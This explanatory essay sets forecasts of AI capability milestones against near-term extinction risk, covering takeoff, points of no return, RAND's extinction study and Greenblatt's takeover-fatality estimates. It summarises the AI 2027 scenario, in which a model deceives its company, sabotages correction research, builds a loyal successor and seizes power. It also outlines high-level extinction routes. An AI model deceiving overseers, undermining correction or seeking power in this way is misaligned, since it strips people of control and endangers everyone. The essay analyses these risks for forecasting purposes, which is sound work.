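# Which AI capability milestone must arrive before 2030 for extinction risk to be near-term

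## Four AI milestones and the path from them to extinction

An AI timeline is an estimate of when artificial intelligence will reach a given level of ability. People are interested in timelines partly because they worry about extinction risk, the chance that AI systems cause the death of every human. People may build systems more capable than themselves, those systems may pursue aims that nobody intended, and people may then be unable to stop them. How soon this could happen depends on when such systems arrive, so forecasts of "advanced AI" before 2030 get a lot of attention.

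Two forecasters can agree on "before 2030" and still be predicting systems that differ greatly in how dangerous they are. One may mean an AI that writes all the software at an AI company, and the other an AI that could overpower every government at once. If only the automated programmer exists, there may still be years to test and restrain what comes after it, but there may be no time left once the more powerful system exists. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) lists six things that people may be timing: a system with particular capabilities, some effect on the physical world, the point of no return (after which human decisions no longer change much), the moment when AI has taken over AI research, a visible AI takeover, and everyone's death.

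Many of the terms for distinguishing these milestones come from the AI Futures Project, a small research group that published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In one of the scenario's two endings, AI systems take control of the world and kill nearly everyone.

### The four milestones

A **superhuman coder** is an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at an AI company does, much faster and more cheaply. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) requires that the company be able to use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, with each agent finishing tasks 30 times as fast as the best engineer. For a company with 1,000 engineers, that means 30,000 agents with the raw output of 900,000 excellent programmers. Such a system could take a vague description of a task, with no ready-made tests, and make the changes across several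 interlocking codebases.

Lifland and Jurkovic's definition of a superhuman coder does not require the ability to judge which software is worth writing. They count carrying out an experiment as coding, but not thinking of the experiment or ranking it against others. They still expect the earliest superhuman coder to be about as good as a median researcher at those two tasks.

An **automated AI researcher** can run the whole of AI research. Besides coding, it has research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run and interpreting their results. Experiments use computing power, which more programming can't supply, so a company with unlimited code but mediocre judgement will waste its chips on poor experiments. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a mathematical model of AI progress, includes a precise version called the "superhuman AI researcher". Its research taste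 must match what the company would have if every researcher there were as good as the best one, using only 1% of the company's computing power. It must also be able to do all the coding. Without human involvement, this system could propose a new training method, write the code, run the trial, spot that a promising result came from a bug, and plan the next trial. It might still be bad at other work, such as law, because the definition covers only AI research.

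A **superhuman general agent** is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The AI Futures Project calls this Top-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI. In the group's model, the system must be able to take over 95% of the remote-work jobs in the United States, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. It need not do them all at once, because there may not be enough chips, but it must be able to do any tenth of them on half of the country's AI computing power. One commenter on the group's blog argued that the definition is useless without such a figure, because a slightly higher threshold can be far harder to reach. The group concedes that its model's method of estimating general skill from AI research skill is very rough.

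A superhuman general agent does the thinking of the best engineers, lawyers and scientists, but it may arrive while people still run the factories, power stations and armies. An exchange in the comments on LessWrong's copy of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a forecast by the same group, illustrates this limit. A reader asked whether the forecasters really expected an AI that could design and program a robot to win a university-level competition if others did the physical work, and the answer was yes.

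The last milestone is a system able to gain a **decisive strategic advantage**, a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized. It means enough power over all rivals, including humanity, to take control of the world and keep it. The other milestones compare an AI with human workers, but this one also depends on how well the rest of the world could resist it. The same system might succeed if governments had already handed AI their weapons and factories, and fail if they had not. This milestone is therefore different from superintelligence, which the AI Futures Project defines by ability alone, as an AI twice as far above the best humans as they are above the median professional. An AI might need more or less ability than that to overpower the world.

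### The preference tests

The AI Futures Project now forecasts a slightly weaker coding milestone, the **automated coder**, instead of the superhuman coder. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) places this milestone at the point where an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) places the automated AI researcher roughly where a company would rather rely on AI alone for its research than have a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI.

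The automated coder is the less demanding of the two coding milestones. It has to match the output of the company's human programmers when they work without AI, using 5% of the company's computing power. At the 1,000-engineer company, that is the work of 1,000 engineers, compared with 900,000 for the superhuman coder. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project described the superhuman coder as only "somewhat stronger", which seems reasonable given how quickly AI gets cheaper and faster. In 2025 Lifland's median estimate was that AI would take about seven months, at the 2024 rate of progress, to go from human cost and speed to the superhuman coder's, with a range from one month to four years.

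Imaginary layoffs make a better test than the familiar phrase "human-level AI", mostly because nobody can say when AI has reached human level. The phrase doesn't specify which human or which tasks, or how to score a system that knows more law than any judge but misreads a simple diagram. Small changes in wording then shift forecasts by decades. The AI Futures Project notes that AI academics surveyed in 2023 gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every possible task and 2116 for the full automation of all occupations, although one would expect those dates to be close together.

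A manager choosing between the engineers and the AI must weigh all the AI's strengths and weaknesses together. An AI that works all night but occasionally misunderstands a request passes if the company would do better with it than with the engineers. The test compares the AI with engineers who work without AI. An AI could therefore pass while the engineers remain employed and useful, because people and AI together may still do better than AI alone.

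The tests have weaknesses. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog pointed out that no company faces the choice, and that a company forced into it might fall behind and fail whichever way it chose, so even watching one choose would not show whether the test had been met. "Would rather" also covers a wide range of cases, from a company that would find the layoffs a painful setback to one that has already made them because the salaries were not worth paying. The project accepted the criticism and asked for a better idea, since the alternatives it had considered all seemed worse.

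A LessWrong reader of the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* raised a problem that is probably more important for assessing risk. AI might make development 10 or 100 times faster before a company could do without its engineers, in which case much of the acceleration would come before the milestone meant to mark it. The AI Futures Project has partly addressed this by giving most weight to labour uplift, meaning how many times faster people do their own work because of AI. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, put the present uplift for programmers at about 2 and the uplift that would mark an automated coder at about 20. Outsiders can at least try to track such a number each quarter.

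### Recursive self-improvement and takeoff

Research automation matters so much because AI that can do AI research could help build better AI. The sceptical essay *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) traces this idea to the mathematician Irving John Good, who in 1965 imagined a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

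This process is now called recursive self-improvement. AI systems do the research that produces more capable successors, with little human work, and each successor does the next round of research better and faster. The word "self" is used loosely, since in practice one model helps build another. Takeoff is the resulting rise from AI that automates AI research to AI far beyond human ability.

The loop need not keep accelerating, because good ideas get harder to find once researchers have used up the easy ones, and experiments still need chips. It accelerates only if each doubling of ability takes less time than the last. As an invented example, suppose the first doubling takes six months. If each later doubling takes 20% less time than the one before, five doublings take about 20 months, and any number would fit within 30 months unless another limit slowed progress. If each takes 20% longer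 instead, five doublings take nearly 45 months and progress keeps slowing. In some of the AI Futures Project's simulations, superintelligence follows the automated AI researcher within months, while in others the acceleration fades and further progress has to wait for more computing power.

Whether recursive self-improvement has already started depends on how strictly one defines it. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026), a survey from September, reserves the term for cases where a gain makes a system better at producing further gains. It finds that existing studies show this only in limited settings and do not yet establish self-improvement that reliably accelerates. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) argues that a crude form is under way, because AI agents now help with every part of training new models.

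The best recent evidence comes from METR, an independent evaluator, which in November 2026 estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Salvaggio points out that Anthropic redacted the evidence METR had found most useful. The estimate fits both views, because AI can speed up AI research a great deal while people still steer it. Mowshowitz adds that no single moment will mark the start of the loop, though it makes sense to say it has begun in earnest once people are increasingly out of it and each advance brings the next one sooner.

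### How a milestone could lead to extinction

A superhuman coder that can only write software cannot overpower anyone, and neither can an AI that is brilliant at AI research but ordinary at everything else. These systems add to extinction risk mainly by speeding the arrival of later ones. Cheap, fast coding lets a company run its experiments sooner, which shortens the wait for an automated AI researcher. That researcher can then drive takeoff, which may produce a superhuman general agent and eventually a system able to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

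That last system could threaten extinction directly, but only if it is misaligned (it has aims its makers did not intend), it acts on those aims, and no person, government or other AI stops it. If any of these conditions is not met, the milestone can arrive early without causing this kind of catastrophe.

In episode 50 of AXRP, a podcast on AI safety, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project explains how *AI 2027* connects the conditions. In the scenario, misalignment grows gradually. Early models flatter people because training rewarded answers that sounded good. Later models acquire aims that the company notices but fails to train out, and eventually one deceives the company on purpose. It stays inside the company because the leading companies own most of the world's AI chips, so a copy that escaped onto the internet would soon fall behind the systems it had left. It sabotages the research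 meant to correct it and builds a successor loyal to its own aims. Managers and officials hand over more and more decisions because the AI makes better ones than they do. Robots build factories that build more robots, and once the AI no longer needs people, it releases a biological weapon.

In this story, an automated AI researcher not only speeds up research but also shapes the aims of the next system. If it is misaligned, corrupts its successor to further its own aims, and isn't stopped, people may have lost control well before any AI is strong enough to take it by force. With this risk in mind, Lifland and colleagues warn that companies are not on track to align such a system, and that using a misaligned one for recursive self-improvement would leave humanity in an extremely bad position.

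The scenario cannot establish how likely any of this is. The team wrote misalignment into the plot largely because most of them already expected it. In the other ending, the company slows down and switches to a safer method, and its AI is aligned, although Lifland told AXRP that the team struggled to write a good outcome that did not depend on luck. He admits to being "generally confused" about the chance that alignment goes well.

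Even a successful takeover might not end in extinction. Lifland puts the chance that a misaligned AI in control would kill everyone at less than 50%, because keeping people alive would take so few of its resources that even a faint concern for them might be enough. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra says that AI would seemingly have to be self-sufficient before it could carry out a full extinction, and she expects self-sufficiency to come fairly late. Until then, an AI that killed the human workers who keep its chips and power stations running would also destroy itself.

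### Whether the milestones must come in this order

The order above is the usual one, but the definitions guarantee only part of it. An automated AI researcher cannot arrive before an automated coder because it must also qualify as one, but it does not have to be a superhuman coder. An AI with superb research judgement and only adequate coding speed could take over AI research before any system could do the work of 900,000 programmers.

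AI may also develop research taste sooner than people assumed. In August 2026, Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project cited preliminary results in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at research taste. The tasks had checkable answers, but much real research has none for months, so the result may not carry over. If it does, the automated coder and the automated AI researcher could arrive at almost the same time.

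General ability tends to come later because companies have chosen to automate AI research first. A guest on the 80,000 Hours podcast described this as the companies' plan, since automated research would let them move faster. They are also training agents for other jobs. According to invertedpassion, AI companies buy thousands of simulated workplaces for this training, built by experts in fields as narrow as cross-border company buyouts. The same post predicts that even the AI at the end of this process will be jagged, far ahead of people at some things and behind at others. If such a system were superhuman at strategy, it might gain a decisive strategic advantage while still failing at many ordinary jobs.

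### From a forecast to a judgement about extinction

A forecast's implications depend on which event has to happen before 2030, which may be extinction itself or something earlier, such as the point of no return. They also depend on which milestone the forecaster is dating, and on what assumptions. With those settled, the reader can estimate the calendar time between each remaining milestone and the next, from the automated coder to the automated AI researcher, then to the superhuman general agent, and then to a system able to gain a decisive strategic advantage. Combining these gaps and counting back from 2030 gives the deadline for the earlier milestone. If the gaps came to two years, for example, and the event were the arrival of the last system, the automated coder would have to exist before 2028. The estimate must also account separately for the chances that the system is misaligned,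 that it acts on its aims and that nobody stops it.

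## Choose the event that must fall before 2030

In September 2026, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* reported that AI researchers had publicly acknowledged some chance of AI "killing off humanity in the next decade". This could mean that everybody might be dead by 2036, or that people might lose control of AI by 2036 and die as a result much later.

"Near-term extinction risk", with a deadline of 2030, has at least three readings. Literally, it means the risk that everyone is dead before 2030. It can also mean the risk that AI has taken over the world before 2030, whether or not anyone has died, or that the point of no return has passed by then, with the takeover and the deaths still to come.

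These events account for three of the six clocks on Mowshowitz's list. The other three track developments that might lead to them, such as AI taking over AI research. In the same post, Mowshowitz calls it realistic, though unlikely, that humanity will pass the point of no return during 2027. He also reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months. Neither is a forecast of when people will die.

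The scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) shows how long before extinction the chance to prevent it can be lost. In the ending where AI wins, the leading company wrongly believes that it has solved alignment. Kokotajlo, commenting on *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, said that if outside researchers worked out how to align a human-level AI in 2028, it would be "too little, too late". By then, the AI has captured enough of the US government to make a shutdown very unlikely. It doesn't release its biological weapons until mid-2030, so even in this fast scenario extinction does not happen before 2030. Cityview (2025), a Des Moines magazine, quoted the passage about the weapons and presented it as a forecast of "Total extinction". The scenario's introduction describes it as one of many possible futures and explains that 2027 was the team's most likely year for very advanced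 AI, with median estimates somewhat later.

Each event requires a different milestone. Extinction before 2030 requires an AI that can overpower humanity, early enough to kill everyone by then, and probably enough machinery to keep the AI running without people. Takeover requires only an AI that can overpower humanity. The point of no return may require much less, perhaps an automated AI researcher that passes bad aims to its successors, or weaker systems that people are no longer willing to switch off.

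Researchers blur these events too. In *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (2026), Amadori, Behrens and colleagues sort expert opinion into three camps and call one the "extinction doctrine". They acknowledge that it includes futures in which people survive under permanent subjugation, but keep the name because extinction is the outcome this camp most often predicts and because they consider the other outcomes about as grave and as hard to undo. That is a fair reason to group the outcomes when discussing how much is at stake, but it doesn't help with dates, since subjugation begins when AI takes over and extinction might follow decades later.

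### Kokotajlo's argument for the point of no return

Kokotajlo makes the case for counting back from the point of no return in *The date of AI Takeover*, a short essay he first posted in 2020. It grew out of conversations about careers, in which people wanted to know when to expect an AI takeover because a plan that takes ten years to produce results is useless if AI takes over in five. Kokotajlo replied that they should ask instead when people working on AI risk will lose the ability to reduce it significantly. That day could come years before any AI governs anyone. He quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who makes the same point about climate change. Because its effects are so delayed, Ord argues, attention should go to "the time when you can do something about it".

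Kokotajlo describes three ways it could become too late to prevent an AI takeover before the takeover happens. In one, a company has built a superhuman agent that is still contained. Nobody knows how to align such a system, rivals are about to finish their own, and there is no time to persuade them of the danger. Somebody will release one, and only another unaligned AI will be able to oppose it. Nobody can prevent the conquest, though it might take years.

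In another, there is no superhuman agent. Weak, narrow systems spread through the economy, and their abilities improve much faster than the methods for keeping them safe. They make so much money that politicians won't slow them down or keep them out of positions of power. The last case requires even less AI capability. Systems that are good at little besides persuasion make public debate so tribal that no company or government will take AI risk seriously, or the community working on the problem falls apart.

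Only the first of these cases involves anything like a superhuman general agent. The others could happen before AI can replace a company's programmers. A forecaster who predicts a point of no return before 2030 therefore hasn't yet named a milestone, and has to say how the options would be lost.

The race between companies seems the most convincing route. It needs only ordinary competition and a shortage of time, although a government that understood the danger could still step in. The political routes are harder to call irreversible, because a bad accident could turn voters against a profitable technology, and they can act on that change of mind as long as people still run the government. Mowshowitz, though alarmed, thought in November 2026 that companies or governments might still agree to slow or pause the most advanced AI development.

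The essay is also vague about whose influence matters and how much of it must be lost. It refers to "we AI risk reducers", but a small charity might lose its influence years before the president of the United States does. It also describes the loss sometimes as being unable to reduce the risk and sometimes as having significantly less influence than before. Mowshowitz's version is stricter and requires that, for practical purposes, human decisions can no longer change the outcome. A reader comparing two dates for the point of no return should check that both forecasters mean the same people and the same loss of influence.

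Passing the point of no return does not guarantee a disaster either. In the race example, Kokotajlo assumes that the AI is unaligned, so the outcome is bad. But people could lose their influence over AI systems that turn out to behave well. The chance that the point of no return passes before 2030 is therefore higher than the chance that it passes by then and catastrophe follows.

### Whether anyone could recognise the moment

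Kokotajlo allows that influence may disappear gradually over several years, and that this may already have begun. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, expects something similar. Its *Q&A* (2026) uses Hemingway's line about going bankrupt, "Gradually, and then suddenly", to describe how an operator might lose control of an advanced model.

Tracking a gradual loss of control requires something to measure, but *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025), from the American policy research organisation RAND, found no clear consensus on which AI capabilities could lead to loss of control or on the best warning signs. A later RAND paper, *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), proposes some measures based on social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make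 decisions. The measures are how decisive coalitions (sets of members who can together settle a choice) are distributed, how small the smallest ones are, and who belongs to them.

Suppose a bank's five-person loan committee can approve a loan with any three votes. If the bank cuts the committee to one person, fewer people decide. If it gives two of the five seats to AI systems, those two need only one human vote to approve a loan. Moon and Boudreaux's measures would register both changes. The bank might instead keep all five people and let an AI choose which applications they see. The committee would look the same, but the AI would have settled most of the cases. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls this "agenda control" and says it would be practically invisible, because nobody would know about the options the AI had left out.

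Boudreaux suggests watching trends in how often people override an AI's recommendation, how long they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision one system handles. He says people might never recover their control because the AIs would have to agree to give it back, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing AI from thousands of institutions would be slow and costly.

The measures are sensible, but nobody knows what values would mean it was too late to restore human decision-making. The model's formal end state, in which a single smallest coalition decides everything, could describe a human dictator as easily as an AI, and people might have lost any practical way back long before reaching it. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations test whether they could restore human decision-making, which is probably more useful. For example, a hospital could try to run for a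 week without its AI systems, and a failure would reveal a problem that counting committee seats would miss.

Mowshowitz thinks the point of no return is a useful idea even if no single moment marks it. He is right, provided forecasters give a range of dates. Anyone planning around that point should use the early part of the range, because people may recognise it only in hindsight.

### From takeover to extinction

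Only the literal reading raises the question of whether AI could kill everyone. RAND published a study of this question in 2025, which its lead author, Michael Vermeer, describes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025). A scientist, an engineer and a mathematician tried to disprove their own hypothesis that no one can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They asked whether an AI could cause extinction, leaving aside whether it would try. They didn't count a collapse of civilisation, because some people would survive it.

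The team found that the blasts, fallout and nuclear winter from a nuclear war would most likely leave survivors, even if an AI could launch all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. People are too spread out, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland.

Disease was more plausible. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and the team thought a few thousand could eventually revive the species. A combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it reached, but the AI would then have to find and kill the communities that had isolated themselves. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes the study, the researchers could not determine whether this was a likely extinction risk or rule it out.

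Deliberate heating of the planet came closest to refuting the hypothesis. Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons of them, less than the mass of plastic made every year, could leave nowhere on Earth habitable. Ordinary carbon emissions wouldn't be enough, since people could move towards the poles. The team called deliberate heating with these gases a true extinction threat, though it was unclear how AI would help bring it about. The methods might also work together. For instance, a less lethal disease might be enough if nuclear strikes then hit the surviving population centres.

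The team concluded that an AI could cause extinction only if it had that objective, controlled the key physical systems, could persuade or deceive people for long enough, and could keep operating without human maintainers.

The study is good evidence that killing everyone is much harder than killing most people, but weaker evidence about what happens after a takeover. Secrecy matters a great deal in its scenarios, because people who noticed millions of tons of strange gases would stop the factories. An AI that already governed the world would have much less need to hide. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025) adds that once people have permanently lost control, an AI doesn't have to kill everyone at once, and could order some people to make weapons for use against the rest. This reply answers RAND's doubts about whether extinction could happen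 eventually, but doesn't show that it would happen before 2030.

Ryan Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (Redwood Research, 2025) is the best-known attempt to estimate the risk of extinction after a takeover. Greenblatt estimates that if misaligned AIs seized effectively all power, about half of the people alive would die on average, and the chance of literal extinction would be about 25%. He describes the notes as low-effort and the subject as very speculative.

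Most of the 25% comes from industrial expansion. If AIs with no interest in people expanded their factories without limit, they might boil the oceans or take the Earth apart for materials, and everyone would die as a side effect. RAND's team held that nobody could bring about its scenarios by accident, but this could happen without any intent to kill people. Like Lifland, Greenblatt thinks AIs would still often spare people, because doing so would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and use less than a billionth of the resources the AIs could eventually reach.

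Greenblatt gives about an 85% chance that AIs would have at least a slight preference for human survival, either because they cared a little themselves or because others, such as aliens they later met, would compensate them for keeping people alive. He gives about a 20% chance that a slight preference wouldn't be enough, because the AIs were impatient, were racing one another, or never acted on it. After some small adjustments, he reaches a 15% chance of extinction from industrial expansion. He adds about 4% for AIs that actively want to kill people or do something equivalent to killing them, and 5% for AIs that kill people during the takeover or to secure it afterwards.

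The 85% figure matters most and is the hardest to support. A commenter on the post accepted the structure of the argument but put the chance that AIs would care even a little at only 10 to 15%. With that figure in Greenblatt's calculation, industrial expansion would kill most people roughly nine times in ten. The argument also doesn't establish that an AI would give up resources to keep people alive just because the share needed is small. A billionth of the reachable universe is still an enormous amount, and an AI that always had a use for more would have a reason to keep it. Lifland's estimate, under 50% for extinction given a takeover, is compatible with Greenblatt's, but both rest mostly on claims that no one can test.

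Greenblatt's 25% also includes any extinction that a takeover causes within 300 years, so it is a poor guide to whether everyone would die within months of a takeover in 2029. Industrial expansion on the scale he describes would take time. If extinction from that expansion is excluded, the remaining chance in his figures is below 10%, and some of those deaths would also come later than the first few months.

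### Why an AI might wait

RAND's team, like Cotra, saw that an AI could destroy itself by killing the workers who keep it running. The team wrote that as people died in the pandemic scenario, the infrastructure AI currently depends on "would almost certainly shut down".

Cotra calls the milestone that removes this obstacle self-sufficient AI. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she defines it as a set of AI systems and supporting machines that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. She thinks AI could plausibly take over the world and hold it securely while still relying on people for important physical work. Extinction would then lag behind takeover, because the AI would have good reason to keep its workers alive.

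Cotra wrote in January 2026 that self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, debating her in Asterisk, gave it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, and his median estimate was 50 years. He argued that robots break down too often, that human hands are very hard to match, and that much of what chip workers know isn't in textbooks. Lee did agree that an AI takeover could in theory come a decade or more before robots could replace people, with the AI running a society of people wearing cameras and earpieces, but he doubted that people would put up with it.

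Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people, which gives a rough idea of how long it would take to replace them with robots. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that factories made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. New factories take at least six to nine months to build, even in China, and the precision gears for robot joints are scarce. If demand jumped enormously at the end of 2027 because robots could do most manual work, Denain and Rivière judge that production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year would be clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. On that path, the world would have at most a few million humanoids at the start of 2030. A robot that worked all night might replace more than one person, and simpler machines would do some of the jobs, but the shortfall would still be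 large.

The lag could be much shorter than this suggests. Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary managers run the factories, and they mostly leave out robots that build other robots. But a superintelligent AI could direct the whole effort with willing human help, as it does in *AI 2027*. Cotra also suggests that such an AI might skip humanoid robots and develop tiny self-replicating machines that are partly biological. Lee's median of 50 years is probably too long for a world that such an AI already controls, since it could put everyone to work building the machines that would replace human workers.

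An AI's need for some human workers would also do little to protect everyone else. Tens of millions of workers, and the people who feed and supply them, might be a small part of a population of eight billion, so billions could die before robots replaced the workers and extinction became possible. Greenblatt thinks a weaker AI would be more likely to kill large numbers of people, because it would find it harder to secure power in any other way.

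### Which event to use

The point of no return is the right event for anyone deciding when to act, because a law on AI testing or a new research programme has to take effect while it can still change the outcome. By the time of a takeover, it would be too late. For a literal prediction, such as a bet that humanity will be extinct by 2030, the right event is everyone's death, and the estimate has to include the time AI needs to become self-sufficient. Takeover is the right event for someone who wants to know when people might lose control of their future, whether or not they survive.

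Suppose that in December 2026 a forecaster expects the point of no return in mid-2028, a takeover in 2029 and extinction in 2033. The forecaster should say that humanity will not be extinct before 2030, but that governments have about 18 months to prevent extinction.

An argument that moves from AI takeover to human extinction must account for the chance that people survive and for the lag between the two events. If a superhuman general agent arrived in 2028 and took over in 2029, people might survive the takeover or die out only after 2030. On Greenblatt's estimate, a 10% chance of takeover before 2030 would imply about a 2.5% chance of extinction, spread over three centuries.

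A sceptic can make the opposite mistake by timing regulation to the date of extinction. Regulation has to come before the point of no return, which could pass while people still run every power station on Earth. The sceptic may well be right that robots won't be able to run the power stations until the 2040s, and that AI therefore can't kill everyone before then, but it doesn't follow that regulation can wait ten years. This is the more dangerous of the two mistakes, because people who make it may not find out until it is too late to act.

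## Find out which milestone a forecast dates, and on what conditions

Forecasters rarely date a takeover or the point of no return. Most date a capability, often called "superintelligence" or "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, a loose term for AI that can match people at most mental work). To use such a date, a reader needs to know which milestone it refers to, whose probability it is, whether it is a median or a most likely year, whether it is a model's unadjusted output, and what it is conditional on. It helps to check these in order, because mistaking the milestone can make a date wrong by decades, whereas confusing a median with a most likely year usually makes it wrong by a year or two.

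### The milestone

In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues forecast that an automated AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, and gave a superhuman general agent a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026), a sceptical reply, describes this as a prediction of superintelligence in 2027. But the AI Futures Project uses "superintelligence" only for systems well beyond a superhuman general agent, and a 35% chance would mean that even the agent probably won't arrive before 2028. The project's headline made theError easier to make by saying that the intelligence explosion looked set for 2027 "after all".

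People also confuse forecasts of losing control with forecasts of death. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel introduced Kokotajlo as someone who believes AI is likely to kill everyone within a few years. Kokotajlo corrected him, saying that unless the companies slow down substantially, people will probably have lost control to misaligned AIs in a couple of years, but that he doesn't think everyone will probably be dead by then.

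Even careful forecasters group different milestones under one label when they look back at old forecasts. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, a January 2026 post from the AI Futures Project, lists Kokotajlo's median for AGI year by year. The entry for November 2020 is 2030, but Kokotajlo wrote at the time that the point of no return had about a 50% chance of coming by 2030. The entry for November 2023 comes from an estimate of when AI could do 99% of fully remote jobs.

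The largest mismatch involves the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which surveyed a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records at predicting world events) in April and May 2026. The institute asked when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. An AI could automate all of AI research and still fail this test by falling short in another occupation, such as tax law, so the 2050 median does not contradict a forecast of automated AI research in 2027.

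### Whose probability

When the AI Futures Project released its new model, the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror wrongly attributed the dates on the model's website to Kokotajlo. The site used Lifland's parameters by default, and there was a note about this in the corner. In January 2026, Lifland's median for a superhuman general agent was about four years later than Kokotajlo's, so it matters whose forecast a newspaper quotes. The project has since made Kokotajlo's parameters the default.

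A single document can also contain several forecasts. Schwarz, whose forecasting company FutureSearch helped write the timelines forecast behind *AI 2027*, points out that the forecast's contributors disagreed about when a superhuman coder would arrive. Nikola Jurkovic's median was 2028, Lifland's was 2030 and FutureSearch's was 2033, so "the *AI 2027* forecast" for the superhuman coder could mean any of the three.

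Company predictions are worse because they may not include a probability. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tries to work out what probability Anthropic assigned to its prediction of very powerful AI by early 2027. Some of the company's statements, such as "we expect", suggest more than 50%, but Anthropic never gave a figure. People at a company may also make forecasts that the company doesn't endorse. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports an estimate by the board member Paul Christiano, who stressed that he was speaking as a private citizen.

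Summaries also introduce smaller errors in probabilities and dates. Patel writes in the introduction to the debate that Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives "around 20%" to an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. In the recording, Erdil says 10–20% over the next three years, which runs to late 2029. Anyone multiplying that probability by others should use the range.

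### Median or most likely year

The most likely year, or mode, is the year with the highest probability. The median is the date by which the milestone has a 50% chance of having arrived. The two differ because an AI milestone can't arrive earlier than now but could arrive decades after the most likely year. Suppose, in April 2025, a forecaster gave a 10% chance to the period from then through 2026, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 10% to 2029 and 45% to all later years combined. The most likely year is 2027, but the median falls in 2029, when the total probability passes 50%.

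Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* reports that Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028 by the time *AI 2027* came out. The team kept 2027 because it was still his most likely year and "because it would be annoying to change". Other members had medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. The post suggests reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario".

Several newspapers then compared the 2027 in the title with the medians that the team published nine months later, and reported a large delay. If 2028 is taken to mean the middle of that year, as in the project's own graph, Kokotajlo's median moved about two and a half years, from mid-2028 to December 2030. Counting from 2027 overstates the change by a year. Some of the articles also implied that the team had once been confident of 2027, which it never was. In the comments on LessWrong's copy of the post, the project said that it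 had written to every publication and that the only one to reply denied any error. The project accepts some of the blame because it had not displayed its old medians prominently.

A median also doesn't show how uncertain a forecast is. Lifland's median for the superhuman coder was 2030, with an 80% interval from 2026 to after 2050.

### Model output or overall judgement

Forecasters who build a mathematical model usually adjust its answer for whatever they think it leaves out. Schwarz lists both the modelled and the adjusted dates as of April 2025. With Lifland's inputs, one model predicted a superhuman coder in 2028, but his overall median was 2030. The two dates were 2027 and 2028 for Jurkovic, and 2032 and 2033 for FutureSearch. They all chose later dates than the model gave, mainly to allow for unforeseen obstacles.

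The adjustment can go the other way. By January 2026, Lifland's forecast for the automated coder was about a year and a half later than his model's, but his forecast for the superhuman general agent was about a year and a half earlier. He thought the model made takeoff too slow because it left out the possibility that AI would speed up chip design and the wider economy.

The current figures are easy to misread in the same way. When Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulations that matched the latest evidence on AI progress, the median date for an automated AI researcher was February 2027. That is not their forecast. Simpler methods gave dates from July 2027 to the middle of 2028, and their overall view, which draws on all of these results, is that an automated AI researcher will probably arrive at some point in 2027. The AI Futures Project has said that its overall views rest partly on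 modelling and partly on intuition. Lifland's habit of overruling the model has worked reasonably well, so the use of intuition is not in itself a reason to prefer the model. In August 2026 he judged that his own forecast of 2030 looked closer to the truth than the December 2028 that one version of the model had produced, though new evidence in November makes that judgment less secure.

### Conditions

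The AI Futures Project's dates assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026), the project admitted that its supporting documents had implied an allowance for slowdowns, while some of its forecasters assumed there would be none. It now forecasts what would happen if AI were developed as fast as is technically feasible.

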